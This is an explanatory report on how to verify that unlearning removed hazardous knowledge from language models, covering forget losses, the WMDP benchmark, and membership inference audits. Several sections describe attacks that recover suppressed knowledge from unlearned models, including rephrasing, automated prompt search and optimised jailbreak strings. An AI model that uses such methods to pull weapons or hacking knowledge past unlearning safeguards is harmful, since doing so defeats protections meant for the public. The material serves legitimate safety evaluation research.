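# Verifying that hazardous knowledge was removed by unlearning

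## What removal means and how models are made to unlearn

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing some of what a trained AI model has learned. The field grew out of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and researchers asked whether a developer could remove one person's records from a finished model without training a new one. More recently, developers of large language models (systems that learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it) have tried the same methods on hazardous knowledge, the facts and skills that could help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or attacking a computer network.

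Checking the result of unlearning is hard because a language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts together. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no clean way to find and delete the weights that hold a given fact. When an unlearned model fails a question about virology, its weights may no longer contain the information (removal, or absence), or they may still contain it but the model has stopped showing it (suppression). The two can't be told apart from the model's answers until somebody tries hard to extract the information.

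### Why developers want the knowledge gone

Developers usually safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the hazardous knowledge, and users can reach it with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to defeat the refusal training) or with fine-tuning (a short round of further training on chosen examples). Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that unlearning is more robust because someone who jailbreaks an unlearned model gets nothing useful from it. Their argument holds only if the knowledge was removed, since a jailbreak could still recover knowledge that was merely suppressed.

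Removing hazardous knowledge matters more when a developer publishes the model's weights. A company that serves a model over the internet can filter requests, monitor accounts and take the model down. Once the weights are public, anyone can run the model without filters and fine-tune it for as long as they like, and the company cannot recall it. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut hacking data from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). A developer with a finished model would have to repeat pretraining to screen the data this way, which *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls impractical. Unlearning is meant to achieve a similar result with some fine-tuning.

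### Forget sets, retain sets and three methods

A developer begins with two collections of text. The forget set holds the data or facts that the model should lose, and the retain set holds what it should keep. Most methods then fine-tune the model to make one combined quantity small, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives in its general form:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_retain(θ)

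θ is the model's weights, each L is a loss (a number that training reduces), and λ sets how much the retain set counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

Several of these losses, and many of the later tests, use log-probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. A difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. If an answer's probability drops from one in ten to one in a thousand, it has lost 4.6 nats.

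Gradient ascent is the oldest and simplest of the three methods. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of the training text, and gradient ascent reverses the procedure to lower the log-probability of the forget set. But log-probability has no lower limit. A drop from one in a thousand to one in a million counts as much as a drop from near certainty to one in a thousand, so the method keeps pushing equally hard on answers the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that under gradient ascent alone the model's general usefulness soon fell to zero and its output turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

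Their remedy, negative preference optimization or NPO, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half and treats every answer in the forget set as dispreferred. For each answer the loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where r is the answer's present probability divided by its probability in the original model, and β is a setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β set to 1, the multiplier is down to about 0.02 by the time the answer has become a hundred times less likely, and the pushing more or less stops. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented biographies of 200 fictitious authors, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, where earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

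Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's outputs. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while the model processes a text. Li and colleagues choose a layer and a fixed random direction, then train the model so that its activations at that layer, on hazardous text, move towards a large multiple of that direction. This makes the activations harder for later layers to use. The retain loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it.

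The forget losses in gradient ascent and NPO measure the probability of particular answers, and the one in RMU measures activations at one layer. None of the three measures what the weights still store, so whether any of these methods removes information has to be tested. Li and colleagues themselves remark that RMU, since it alters so few layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

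### WMDP and AUROC

Researchers cannot safely publish a test of how to build a weapon, so Li and colleagues built a substitute, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, covering precursors to dangerous knowledge, closely related topics, and components of it. Specialists wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the team removed any that reviewers flagged as sensitive. The team kept 122 of the excluded biology questions as a private set. A model's accuracy on that set was close to its accuracy on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the benchmark is a reasonable proxy for hazardous knowledge.

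Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 63.7 per cent on WMDP's biology questions before RMU and 31.2 per cent after it; on cybersecurity it fell from 44.0 to 28.2. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, though the loss was large in the MMLU subjects nearest the target, virology and computer security. The forget sets were biology papers and passages from GitHub, not the test questions, so the drop cannot come from the model learning to fail particular questions. Li and colleagues did not apply RMU to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to ordinary ability. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses WMDP's texts as its forget set and RMU as a baseline.

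Accuracy suits questions that have a right answer. Many audits instead give each item a score, such as the log-probability of a passage, and the auditor then measures how well the score separates two groups. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. Suppose an auditor has 100 passages that were in the training data and 100 that were not. Pairing each training passage with each of the others gives 10,000 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the training passage scores higher, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the score separates the groups no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

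### Three definitions of removal

An auditor needs a definition of removal that a test could contradict, and "the weights no longer carry the information" is too vague for that. The literature contains three testable definitions.

Under the retraining definition, unlearning succeeds if the unlearned model matches the retrained reference, which is the model the same procedure would have produced without the forget set. Bogen and colleagues note that the field calls retraining from scratch the "gold standard". The match is between distributions, because two training runs on identical data do not give identical models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) reports that rebuilding the reference from independent runs shifted the results for individual facts by as much as 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. A minority of methods come with a proved bound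 on the mismatch between the unlearned model and the reference.

The definition also limits how much a model should forget. The retrained reference model will usually get some questions about the deleted material right, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) concludes that a successfully unlearned model should get them right too. *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls the error that retraining leaves on the deleted target the "deletion floor". A method that raises error far above this floor has suppressed more than retraining would, so the resulting model matches the reference less closely.

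Deeb and Roger propose an information definition, which needs no reference model. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948. Now imagine that history had gone the other way, that the training texts said 1949, and that the developer trained and unlearned a model in just the same manner. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights in the two cases should show no predictable difference. Chance may make them differ; the founding year may not. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete when

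I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. With both years equally likely beforehand, the most that the weights can reveal is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

This standard is strict enough that a model can fail it even if it always refuses the question. A model that unlearning has taught to say 1949 can also fail, since anyone who knew of the reversal could work out the true answer. Deeb and Roger restrict the standard to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because general knowledge already rules out some answers, such as a founding date a million years ago. An auditor also can't compute I from a single finished model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it indirectly by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

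Under the adversary definition, knowledge has been removed if no adversary with a stated budget of access, data and computing can recover it, regardless of what the weights contain. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes the ideal as a model that stays unable to show the unwanted behaviour under extraction attacks, in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and after small amounts of fine-tuning.

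Whether unlearning withstands an attack depends on the attacker's resources. Li and colleagues attacked a larger model, Yi-34B, with an automated search for strings of text that break refusals, using one question from biology and one from cybersecurity. The search extracted the answers from the original model in fewer than 50 steps. The RMU version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor. However, Deeb and Roger cite later work in which people broke RMU with handwritten jailbreaks. Li and colleagues also excluded fine-tuning from their threat model, reasoning that a company that keeps its weights private can always unlearn last, just before it serves the model. That reasoning doesn't apply to published weights, which others can fine-tune after the unlearning.

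A model can meet one definition of removal and fail another, even in simple cases. Suppose a developer wants to remove the WHO's founding year and puts one document, a history of the organisation, in the forget set. A model retrained without that history still answers 1948, because hundreds of other documents state the year. An unlearned model that answers 1948 therefore satisfies the retraining definition. It fails the information definition because its weights clearly depend on the year, and it fails the adversary definition because a single question recovers the year. If the developer continues unlearning until the model can only guess the year, the model no longer matches the retrained one. A model can also satisfy the adversary definition but fail the information definition. If its weights held the year under strong encryption, no realistic adversary could extract it, but the weights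 would still contain all the information.

### A record's influence and a capability

Much of the confusion in this literature comes from using "unlearning" for both removing the influence of particular training data and removing the knowledge itself. Someone who asks a company to delete their medical record wants the first. On this view, the model may still produce a sentence from the record if it could have done so without the record. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* proposes calling the first aim "untraining" and keeping "unlearning" for the second. *Position* (2026) would instead reserve "machine unlearning" for equivalence to retraining and rename other methods suppression, editing or alignment. The labels conflict, but both papers draw much the same distinction.

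Unlearning for safety has to remove a capability, whichever documents it came from. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, regard privacy as the most viable use of unlearning because the target is a set of identifiable data points. Capabilities are harder to remove. A model that has lost a particular chemical synthesis route may rebuild it by combining harmless chemistry that it kept. Bogen and colleagues make a related point about the retrained reference. A developer can delete a specific paper on designing novel viruses from the data, but no list of files corresponds to "how to synthesize a toxic molecule", because that is a pattern spread over many texts.

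*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) sets equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set as the minimum defence for hazardous knowledge, and reports that no family of methods it reviewed achieves this. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) holds that having parameters similar to a retrained model's is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping a target out of a model's output. Much of this disagreement depends on what the forget set contains. If it contained every text from which the model could learn or work out the hazardous knowledge, the retrained model would lack the capability, and matching it would be enough. If it contains only a few thousand papers, a model that matches the retrained one perfectly may still have most of the capability.

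### What an auditor may hold

Which definition anyone can test depends on what the developer hands over.

| The auditor holds | This allows the auditor to |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | ask questions, try jailbreaks and, if the service returns log-probabilities, score passages |
| The unlearned weights | read activations and fine-tune the model |
| Both checkpoints, the model before and after unlearning | see which weights changed, and compare how the two models respond to the same fine-tuning |
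| The training data | look for sources that the forget set missed and, with enough computing power, train the retrained reference |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can disprove removal by eliciting answers too numerous and specific to be guesses, but cannot prove removal, because an untried prompt might still elicit the knowledge. Access to the weights lets the auditor try the attacks that matter most for a published model. Having the checkpoints from before and after unlearning provides a baseline, without which it is hard to tell whether a fine-tuned model has recovered old knowledge or learned it anew. Applying the retraining definition requires the training data, which developers seldom release. Outsiders can compare the RMU model before and after unlearning, which is unusual, because Li and colleagues published their datasets, code and models, and the original Zephyr-7B is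 public.

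## What a model's answers can show

Developers usually support a claim of removal by showing that the model's accuracy on hazardous questions has fallen towards 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent after RMU. By this formula, it knew about 52 per cent of the answers beforehand and about 8 per cent afterwards. Luck is unlikely to explain the remaining 8 per cent, because a model that only guessed on 1,273 questions would score within 2.4 points of 25 per cent about 95 per cent of the time.

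The calculation makes two assumptions that fail on the WMDP benchmark: that a model without the knowledge guesses at random, and that a model with the knowledge uses it.

### Right answers without the knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the biology questions, known as WMDP-Bio. The formula above would convert that score to 28 per cent of answers known, although the rule involves no biology. The paper also found that three language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown the four options without the question.

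O'Brien and colleagues' first fix was to screen the questions. All three models had answered 405 of them correctly, compared with about 20 expected from independent random guessing. They dropped those questions and kept the other 868. A model they had trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3 per cent on the dropped questions and 43.2 per cent on the ones they kept. The screening probably removed some valid questions, because a model that knows virology can sometimes tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. The remaining questions may also contain clues that the three models missed.

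The second repair stops the model from comparing the options at all. The evaluator runs the model four times, each time with the question and a single answer, and gives each answer the score

(1/|a|) · log P(a | q)

where q is the question, a is the answer and |a| is the answer's length in tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by length, short answers would have an unfair advantage, because every extra token lowers the total log-probability. A ten-token answer with a total of −20 nats scores −2 and beats a four-token answer with a total of −10, which scores −2.5. Some questions make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" among the options. O'Brien and colleagues excluded 197 of these, which left 1,076.

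Filtered models, which the same team pretrained from scratch on data without the hazardous topic, can be used to check how well the repairs work. These models scored 40 to 41 per cent on the full WMDP-Bio and about 34 per cent on the screened set. Their scores fell to near 25 per cent only when the team scored each answer separately. Perhaps ordinary biology was enough to answer some questions, or the filter missed a few relevant texts. Either way, an unlearned model that scores 34 per cent on the screened set does about as well as models trained on hardly any of the material.

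The cybersecurity questions have a similar weakness. A model can sometimes guess the right answer by choosing the longest option, which can make forgotten knowledge seem to return. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, looked at 28 questions from WMDP-Cyber after an attack meant to recover what a model had unlearned. The right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 questions where accuracy rose, and in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but some of the apparent recovery may have been better guessing.

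Even a successful method might not reach 25 per cent, because a model could lose everything it learned from the forget set and still answer questions whose answers it learned elsewhere. *SHRED* (2026) searched WMDP's forget set for distinctive words from the correct answers. It found at least one for 92.9 per cent of the biology questions but only 46.1 per cent of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences.

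### Low scores without forgetting

A score near 25 per cent on a four-option test may not come from guessing. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) added a fifth option to WMDP-Bio: "Sorry, I don't know the answer". The original model chose it 12.4 per cent of the time, the RMU model 62.5 per cent and the NPO model 94.2 per cent. They conclude that NPO effectively removes the knowledge, but the result fits suppression equally well. Training that pushes a model away from the original four answers would lead it to choose the fifth even if its weights still held the correct one.

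Other models seem to give the same letter whatever the question. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, applied RMU and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, to the open model Llama-3-8B. Both versions scored exactly 24.67 per cent on WMDP-Bio under several kinds of prompt. Scores from random guessing would vary around 25 per cent. A model that always answered B would get the same score under every prompt, equal to the share of questions whose answer is B, and the score would not measure what it knows.

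General damage to a model can also lower its score on hazardous questions. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that a Zephyr-7B model scored 26.3 per cent on general questions after gradient ascent. The model could answer hardly anything, so its failure on hazardous questions is not a sign of targeted forgetting.

### Refusing and forgetting

A result from October 2026 shows how far refusing and forgetting can come apart. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran gradient ascent on texts about hacking, but let the weights change only in directions that harmless questions from neighbouring topics barely use. The aim was to spare legitimate knowledge. On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, the results were:

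| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with 519 open-ended hazardous requests | 17.92% | 1.54% |
| Accuracy on 1,987 WMDP-Cyber questions | 49.32% | 48.01% |

The number of hazardous requests the model complied with fell from 93 to 8, and it still complied with every harmless counterpart. On the multiple-choice test it lost 26 right answers out of 980. An auditor could therefore report near-total success or almost no change, depending on which of the two results they had.

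The training included no examples of refusals. Ronchetti's explanation is that Qwen already refused most hazardous requests, and making technical text less likely led it to refuse nearly all of them. In support of this, SmolLM3-3B, which had complied with 98.8 per cent of the requests, did not start refusing after the same treatment. On Granite-4.2-3B the WMDP-Cyber score did fall, from 38.4 to 28.1 per cent, but so did general accuracy on MMLU, from 52.4 to 32.3. Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers the model towards refusal and does not erase the underlying facts.

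The hazardous requests and the WMDP questions differ in content as well as form, so this experiment alone can't show that form explains the result. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, held the content fixed. They removed the options from the WMDP questions and repeatedly asked each one of two ordinary chat models that had not undergone unlearning. The models refused a substantial share of these open questions but almost none of the multiple-choice versions. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions they usually refused in open form as on those they never refused. At least in these two models, refusal did not indicate whether the model knew the answer.

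### Asking harder

Asking a question in other ways can reveal knowledge that the weights still hold but a plain question misses. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Cooper Stickland, 2024) reports an early test, in which rephrasing the questions or putting five solved examples from other subjects before them could raise accuracy more than tenfold. The largest rises were in a Llama-3-8B model unlearned with LLMU, a gradient-ascent method, where accuracy went from 3.0 to 37.4 per cent on WMDP-Bio and from 1.0 to 17.8 per cent on WMDP-Cyber.

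These multiples sound more dramatic than they are because the model at first mostly gave no valid answer, which put its starting scores far below the guessing rate. On the biology questions it did answer, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time before any rephrasing and 48.6 per cent afterwards, so the rephrasing mainly got it to answer more often. Still, its score of 37.4 per cent on all questions was higher than guessing would yield, so it had evidently kept some of the knowledge. Testing revealed much less knowledge in the RMU version of the same model, whose accuracy on the biology questions it answered was 29.6 per cent before rephrasing and 30.4 per cent after.

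Later tests automate the search for a better question. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to propose new wordings, kept the most successful and varied them again, for up to 4,220 attempts per question. The test covered 100 WMDP-Bio questions and six versions of Llama-3-8B, each put through a different unlearning method. The six versions scored between 21 and 32 per cent when asked plainly, and between 31 and 93 per cent after the search.

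It is unclear how much of that rise is recovered knowledge. The second model had the right answer, and a question counted as recovered if a single wording made the right letter the most probable. A model with no knowledge of the material, whose choice changed at random with each rewording, would pick the right letter at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94 per cent. The search could also put clues into the question. Rybak and colleagues instructed the second model not to list the options, but also to add keywords unique to the correct answer when the target model was undecided. In one of their published examples, the reworded question differs in meaning from the original and points towards the right option. They report no results for a model that had never learned the material, which would have been a good control.

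Rybak and colleagues' results on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, are stronger evidence because the model has to write out the answer instead of choosing from four options. The unlearned models revealed between 0 and 4.75 per cent of 400 facts when asked plainly, and between 8.25 and 60 per cent after the search. For these questions, the researchers did forbid the second model to include the answer or parts of it, but subtler hints in the wording could still account for some of the rise.

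Diamant and colleagues compared five unlearning methods by running several attacks on each model and reporting the highest score that any of them reached. They also wrote 100 harmless questions on neighbouring topics in biology, to see what else the model had lost. For Llama-3-8B, the percentages of right answers were:

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio, asked plainly | WMDP-Bio, strongest attack | Harmless neighbouring questions |
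|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | not reported | 100 |
| RMU | 25.0 | 28.1 | 26 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 49.1 | 48 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 54.2 | 36 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 60.1 | 29 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 62.5 | 38 |

RMU and SimNPO look alike when the questions are plain, and the attack separates them by 32 points. Diamant and colleagues credit RMU with robust erasure. The last column suggests a less flattering reading, since this RMU model did no better than guessing on harmless biology either, and its MMLU score had dropped from 60 to 40. It may have become too damaged for any question to get an answer out of it. (A language model wrote the harmless questions, and no biologist checked them, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

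The high scores in the attack column raise the opposite worry, that the attack itself supplied the answers. Diamant and colleagues rejected one automated method because its prompts leaked clues. All five scores in that column come from an attack that adds automatically optimised text to the questions, and Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that such text can carry information too. They overtrained a copy of a small Llama model on WMDP-Bio, optimised the text on that copy, then gave the text to the original model. The original's accuracy rose from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, although it had not undergone unlearning. SimNPO's gain of 34 points is much larger, so some of it is probably recovered knowledge.

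Feng and colleagues also found that the size of a recovery depends on how the evaluator reads the answer. Under this kind of attack, accuracy on WMDP-Bio was 53.9 per cent when they took the most probable letter and 26.3 per cent when the model had to write the answer out. Someone misusing a model would mostly need the written answer, but a model that can only recognise the right option would still help a person choosing between a few candidates. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones.

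### Why right and wrong answers carry different weight

If a model answers correctly more often than guessing would allow, and neither the answer options nor the test itself could have supplied the answers, the model has the knowledge. One such result is enough to show this, however many other attempts fail. A wrong answer is ambiguous, as *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) points out. The model may lack the knowledge, or it may be hiding it, abstaining, repeating one letter or broken. The auditor may also not have found the right wording.

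Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, measured how easily an auditor can miss a prompt that reveals hidden knowledge. They planted secrets in language models and fixed a list of 4,096 allowed prompts for each secret. Running the whole list identified 30 cases in which at least one prompt made the model reveal the secret. An auditor who tried 256 prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41 per cent of those cases. Anyone can confirm a leak by running the same prompt again, but an auditor may have to run the entire list to rule leaks out. No complete list exists for a real model, so a finite number of questions cannot certify that knowledge is absent.

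## Membership inference audits

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, so auditors also measure how well the model predicts the deleted texts. A language model usually predicts text from its training data a little better than similar text it never saw. Membership inference is a statistical test that uses this difference to decide whether a given text was in the training data. If the test can't identify the deleted texts after unlearning, developers often take that as evidence that the model has forgotten them.

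Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the test as a game in *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*. One player trains a model and flips a coin. On heads, she picks a record from the training data, and on tails, she picks one from the same population that was not in the training data. The other player receives the record and the model and has to say how the coin landed. Many problems in real audits involve the requirement that both records come from the same population.

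### Scoring a record

The simplest score is the record's loss, the average surprise per token:

L(θ; z) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1})

where z is the record, T is its length in tokens and θ is the model's weights. At a loss of 2 nats, the model gives a typical token a probability of about 0.14. A low loss suggests that the model has seen the text before.

But some text is easy for any model. A standard copyright notice might have a loss of 1.5 nats whether or not the model trained on it, while training might lower the loss on a technical abstract from 3.0 to 2.4. Going by loss alone, an auditor would wrongly pick the notice as the training record. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, correct for this by dividing by the loss under the base model θ₀, the model as it was before fine-tuning:

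s(z) = L(θ; z) / L(θ₀; z)

The notice now scores 1 and the abstract 0.8, and the lower score belongs to the record the model trained on.

The likelihood-ratio attack, known as LiRA, makes the correction record by record, at far greater cost. The auditor trains many reference models on random subsets of the data, so that some saw the record and others did not, and computes the record's loss under each. The score is

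Λ(z) = p(observed loss | trained with z) / p(observed loss | trained without z)

Suppose the loss on the record averages 2.9 nats in the models trained on it and 3.0 in those that were not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed and the audited model's loss is 2.85, that value is about 2.7 times as likely if the model was trained on the record as if it was not.

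The auditor then chooses a threshold and calls every record beyond it a member. A strict threshold gives few false alarms but misses many members. AUROC avoids this choice by measuring how well the scores rank members above non-members across all thresholds. Auditors can also convert the rates of false alarms and misses at a threshold into a bound on epsilon, the parameter of differential privacy.

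A membership inference audit compares the model's loss on the deleted records with its loss on records it never trained on. A model that had seen neither group would predict both about equally well, so the AUROC for telling them apart by loss should be about 0.5. An AUROC far above or below 0.5 counts as a failure. Gradient ascent, for instance, can raise the loss on deleted records so far above the loss on ordinary unseen text that the deleted records can be identified.

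Wang and colleagues doubt that a test for yes-or-no membership suits approximate unlearning, which may leave a record partly forgotten. Attacks that use only models trained without the record tend to misclassify easily predicted text as training data. Attacks that train new models on each record can take more compute than the retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. Wang and colleagues instead use the original model as an example of one that saw the record, which requires no extra training, and place the unlearned model on a scale from 0 (no trace of fitting) to 1 (fully fitted).

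### Checking the test on a retrained model

Interpreting a score of 0.5 as forgetting assumes that properly deleted records would look like the comparison records. Gulati and Wunder tested this assumption using models known never to have trained on the deleted records.

They used two public benchmarks, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (passages from books), and two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In each run they fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, of which 200 formed the forget set and 800 the retain set. They then went back to the base model and repeated the fine-tuning with only the 800. This second model was the retrained reference. A sound test should find nothing unusual about the 200 records in it, so they accepted a comparison group only if the reference's AUROC fell between 0.45 and 0.55. The averages over three runs were:

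| Comparison group | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| ArxivMIA, the benchmark's unseen records | 0.474 | 0.473 |
| BookMIA, the benchmark's unseen records | 0.122 | 0.257 |
| BookMIA, unused records from the same source as the forget set | not run | 0.523 |

An AUROC of 0.122 means that the deleted and comparison records were ranked in the same order in 88 per cent of pairs. An auditor who trusted the BookMIA test would have declared that deletion had failed in models never fine-tuned on the deleted passages.

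The comparison group caused the problem. BookMIA labels passages by whether a base model probably saw them in pretraining, and each label covers a different set of books. Gulati and Wunder had drawn their fine-tuning records from the "seen" books, while the benchmark's unseen records came from the others. Fine-tuning on 800 passages from the first set probably also changed how well the model predicted the 200 it had not trained on. When they replaced the comparison group with 300 unused passages from the same source, the AUROC for Qwen moved to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem and only for one model, so it explains that case but doesn't show that BookMIA is flawed in general. Checking the base models before fine-tuning would not have revealed the mismatch, because that check gave about 0.46 on both benchmarks.

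### Passing by breaking the model

Even with a valid comparison group, a badly damaged model can pass the audit, because it predicts all text poorly and its scores no longer separate training text from unseen text. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each unlearned model to have a membership AUROC between 0.45 and 0.55. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, could also rise by at most 10 per cent on both retained and held-out text, and the training run had to finish without numerical breakdown.

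The remaining condition concerned how selectively the loss had moved. For a set of records P and the forget set F, they computed

shift(P) = [L(unlearned; P) − L(fine-tuned; P)] / [L(retrained; F) − L(fine-tuned; F)]

A shift of 1 on the forget set means that unlearning raised the loss as much as retraining did. The shift had to be at least 0.5 on the forget set and no more than 0.2 in either direction on the retain set. For example, if retraining raised the forget set's loss from 2.0 to 2.5 nats, unlearning had to raise it by at least 0.25 nats and could change the retain set's loss by at most 0.1 nats.

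Control runs measured how much of this shift can occur without deletion. Repeating the original fine-tuning with different random seeds produced a shift of about zero. An ordinary update on 200 new records produced shifts of 0.132 on ArxivMIA and 0.063 on BookMIA, so routine updates can look like a small amount of forgetting.

On ArxivMIA with Llama, the retrained reference met every condition in all three runs. No tested setting of gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB did. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained records and diverge from them on deleted ones. Gulati and Wunder added continued training on the retain set to both gradient ascent and NPO. Weak gradient ascent moved the loss too little, and strong gradient ascent ruined the model. Four of seven strengths had an average membership AUROC in the accepted range, so a membership test alone would have passed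 them. In all four, however, perplexity on retained text had risen, by a factor of about 13 in the mildest case and 49 million in the worst.

These results come from small models, small forget sets and a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights. The retrained reference model also took fewer training steps than the original (150 versus 186), so the two differed in more than the deleted data. The finding that damaging a model can improve its membership score does not depend on these details.

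### Texts from pretraining

Gulati and Wunder's models were fine-tuned on each record six times. Most hazardous knowledge comes from pretraining, where a text may appear once among many millions of others and membership is much harder to detect.

For years, researchers did not know whether membership inference performed poorly on large models because the attacks were weak. They had mostly skipped the reference models to save money. Some reported AUROCs of about 0.8, but their unseen texts were published after the model's training cutoff, so the scores may have reflected the texts' age rather than membership. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger attack. They pretrained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them using LiRA with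 128 reference models.

When the target models had trained for one pass on the usual amount of data for their size, the highest AUROC was 0.699, on an 85-million-parameter model. The billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.553. More passes made detection easier, raising the AUROC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were also easier to detect. Many individual verdicts were close to arbitrary and could change with the random order of the training data.

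This leaves a pretraining audit with very little to measure. One of the models, with 489 million parameters, had an AUROC of 0.547 even though nobody had deleted anything from it. That is within the range Gulati and Wunder accept as chance, although they set the range for fine-tuning and do not claim that it applies to pretraining. A value near 0.5 after unlearning is informative only if the same test gave a clearly higher value beforehand.

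Today's leading models are far larger than any that Hayes and colleagues trained, and the effect of scale on membership inference is uncertain. In their experiments, larger models were easier to attack when the amount of training data was fixed, but there was no steady trend when the data grew with the model.

### Detecting the deletion itself

An auditor who has the models from before and after unlearning can also try to infer which records the developer targeted. The simplest method is to subtract each record's loss in the earlier model from its loss in the later one and flag the records with the largest increases.

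Gulati and Wunder tried this on their retrained references, where the deletions were complete. The loss change and a related gradient-based score separated deleted from retained records with AUROCs of 0.9936 to 0.9999. When they projected the results to one deleted record for every 100 kept, precision, the share of flagged records that had actually been deleted, fell to between 0.365 and 0.793.

Precision falls because the kept records so heavily outnumber the deleted ones. With π as the share of records deleted, t as the share of those that the auditor flags and f as the share of kept records flagged by mistake,

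precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose an auditor tests 200 deleted records and 800 kept ones, and flags 196 of the deleted records and 4 of the kept ones as deleted. Then 98 per cent of the flags are correct. With only one deleted record per 100 kept ones, the same error rates would give 0.98 correct flags for every 0.5 false ones, and precision would drop to about 66 per cent.

The near-perfect AUROCs came from models that had never been fine-tuned on the deleted records, so a clear trace of deletion is not evidence that deletion failed. It is not evidence of success either, because a method that only suppresses a text also raises the model's loss on that text.

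An auditor who has only the model after unlearning can still find traces of the process. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found persistent fingerprints of unlearning in models' behaviour and internal activations. Deepak, Mou and colleagues, in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, note that an adversary may work out which subjects a developer chose to remove even when no question retrieves anything about them.

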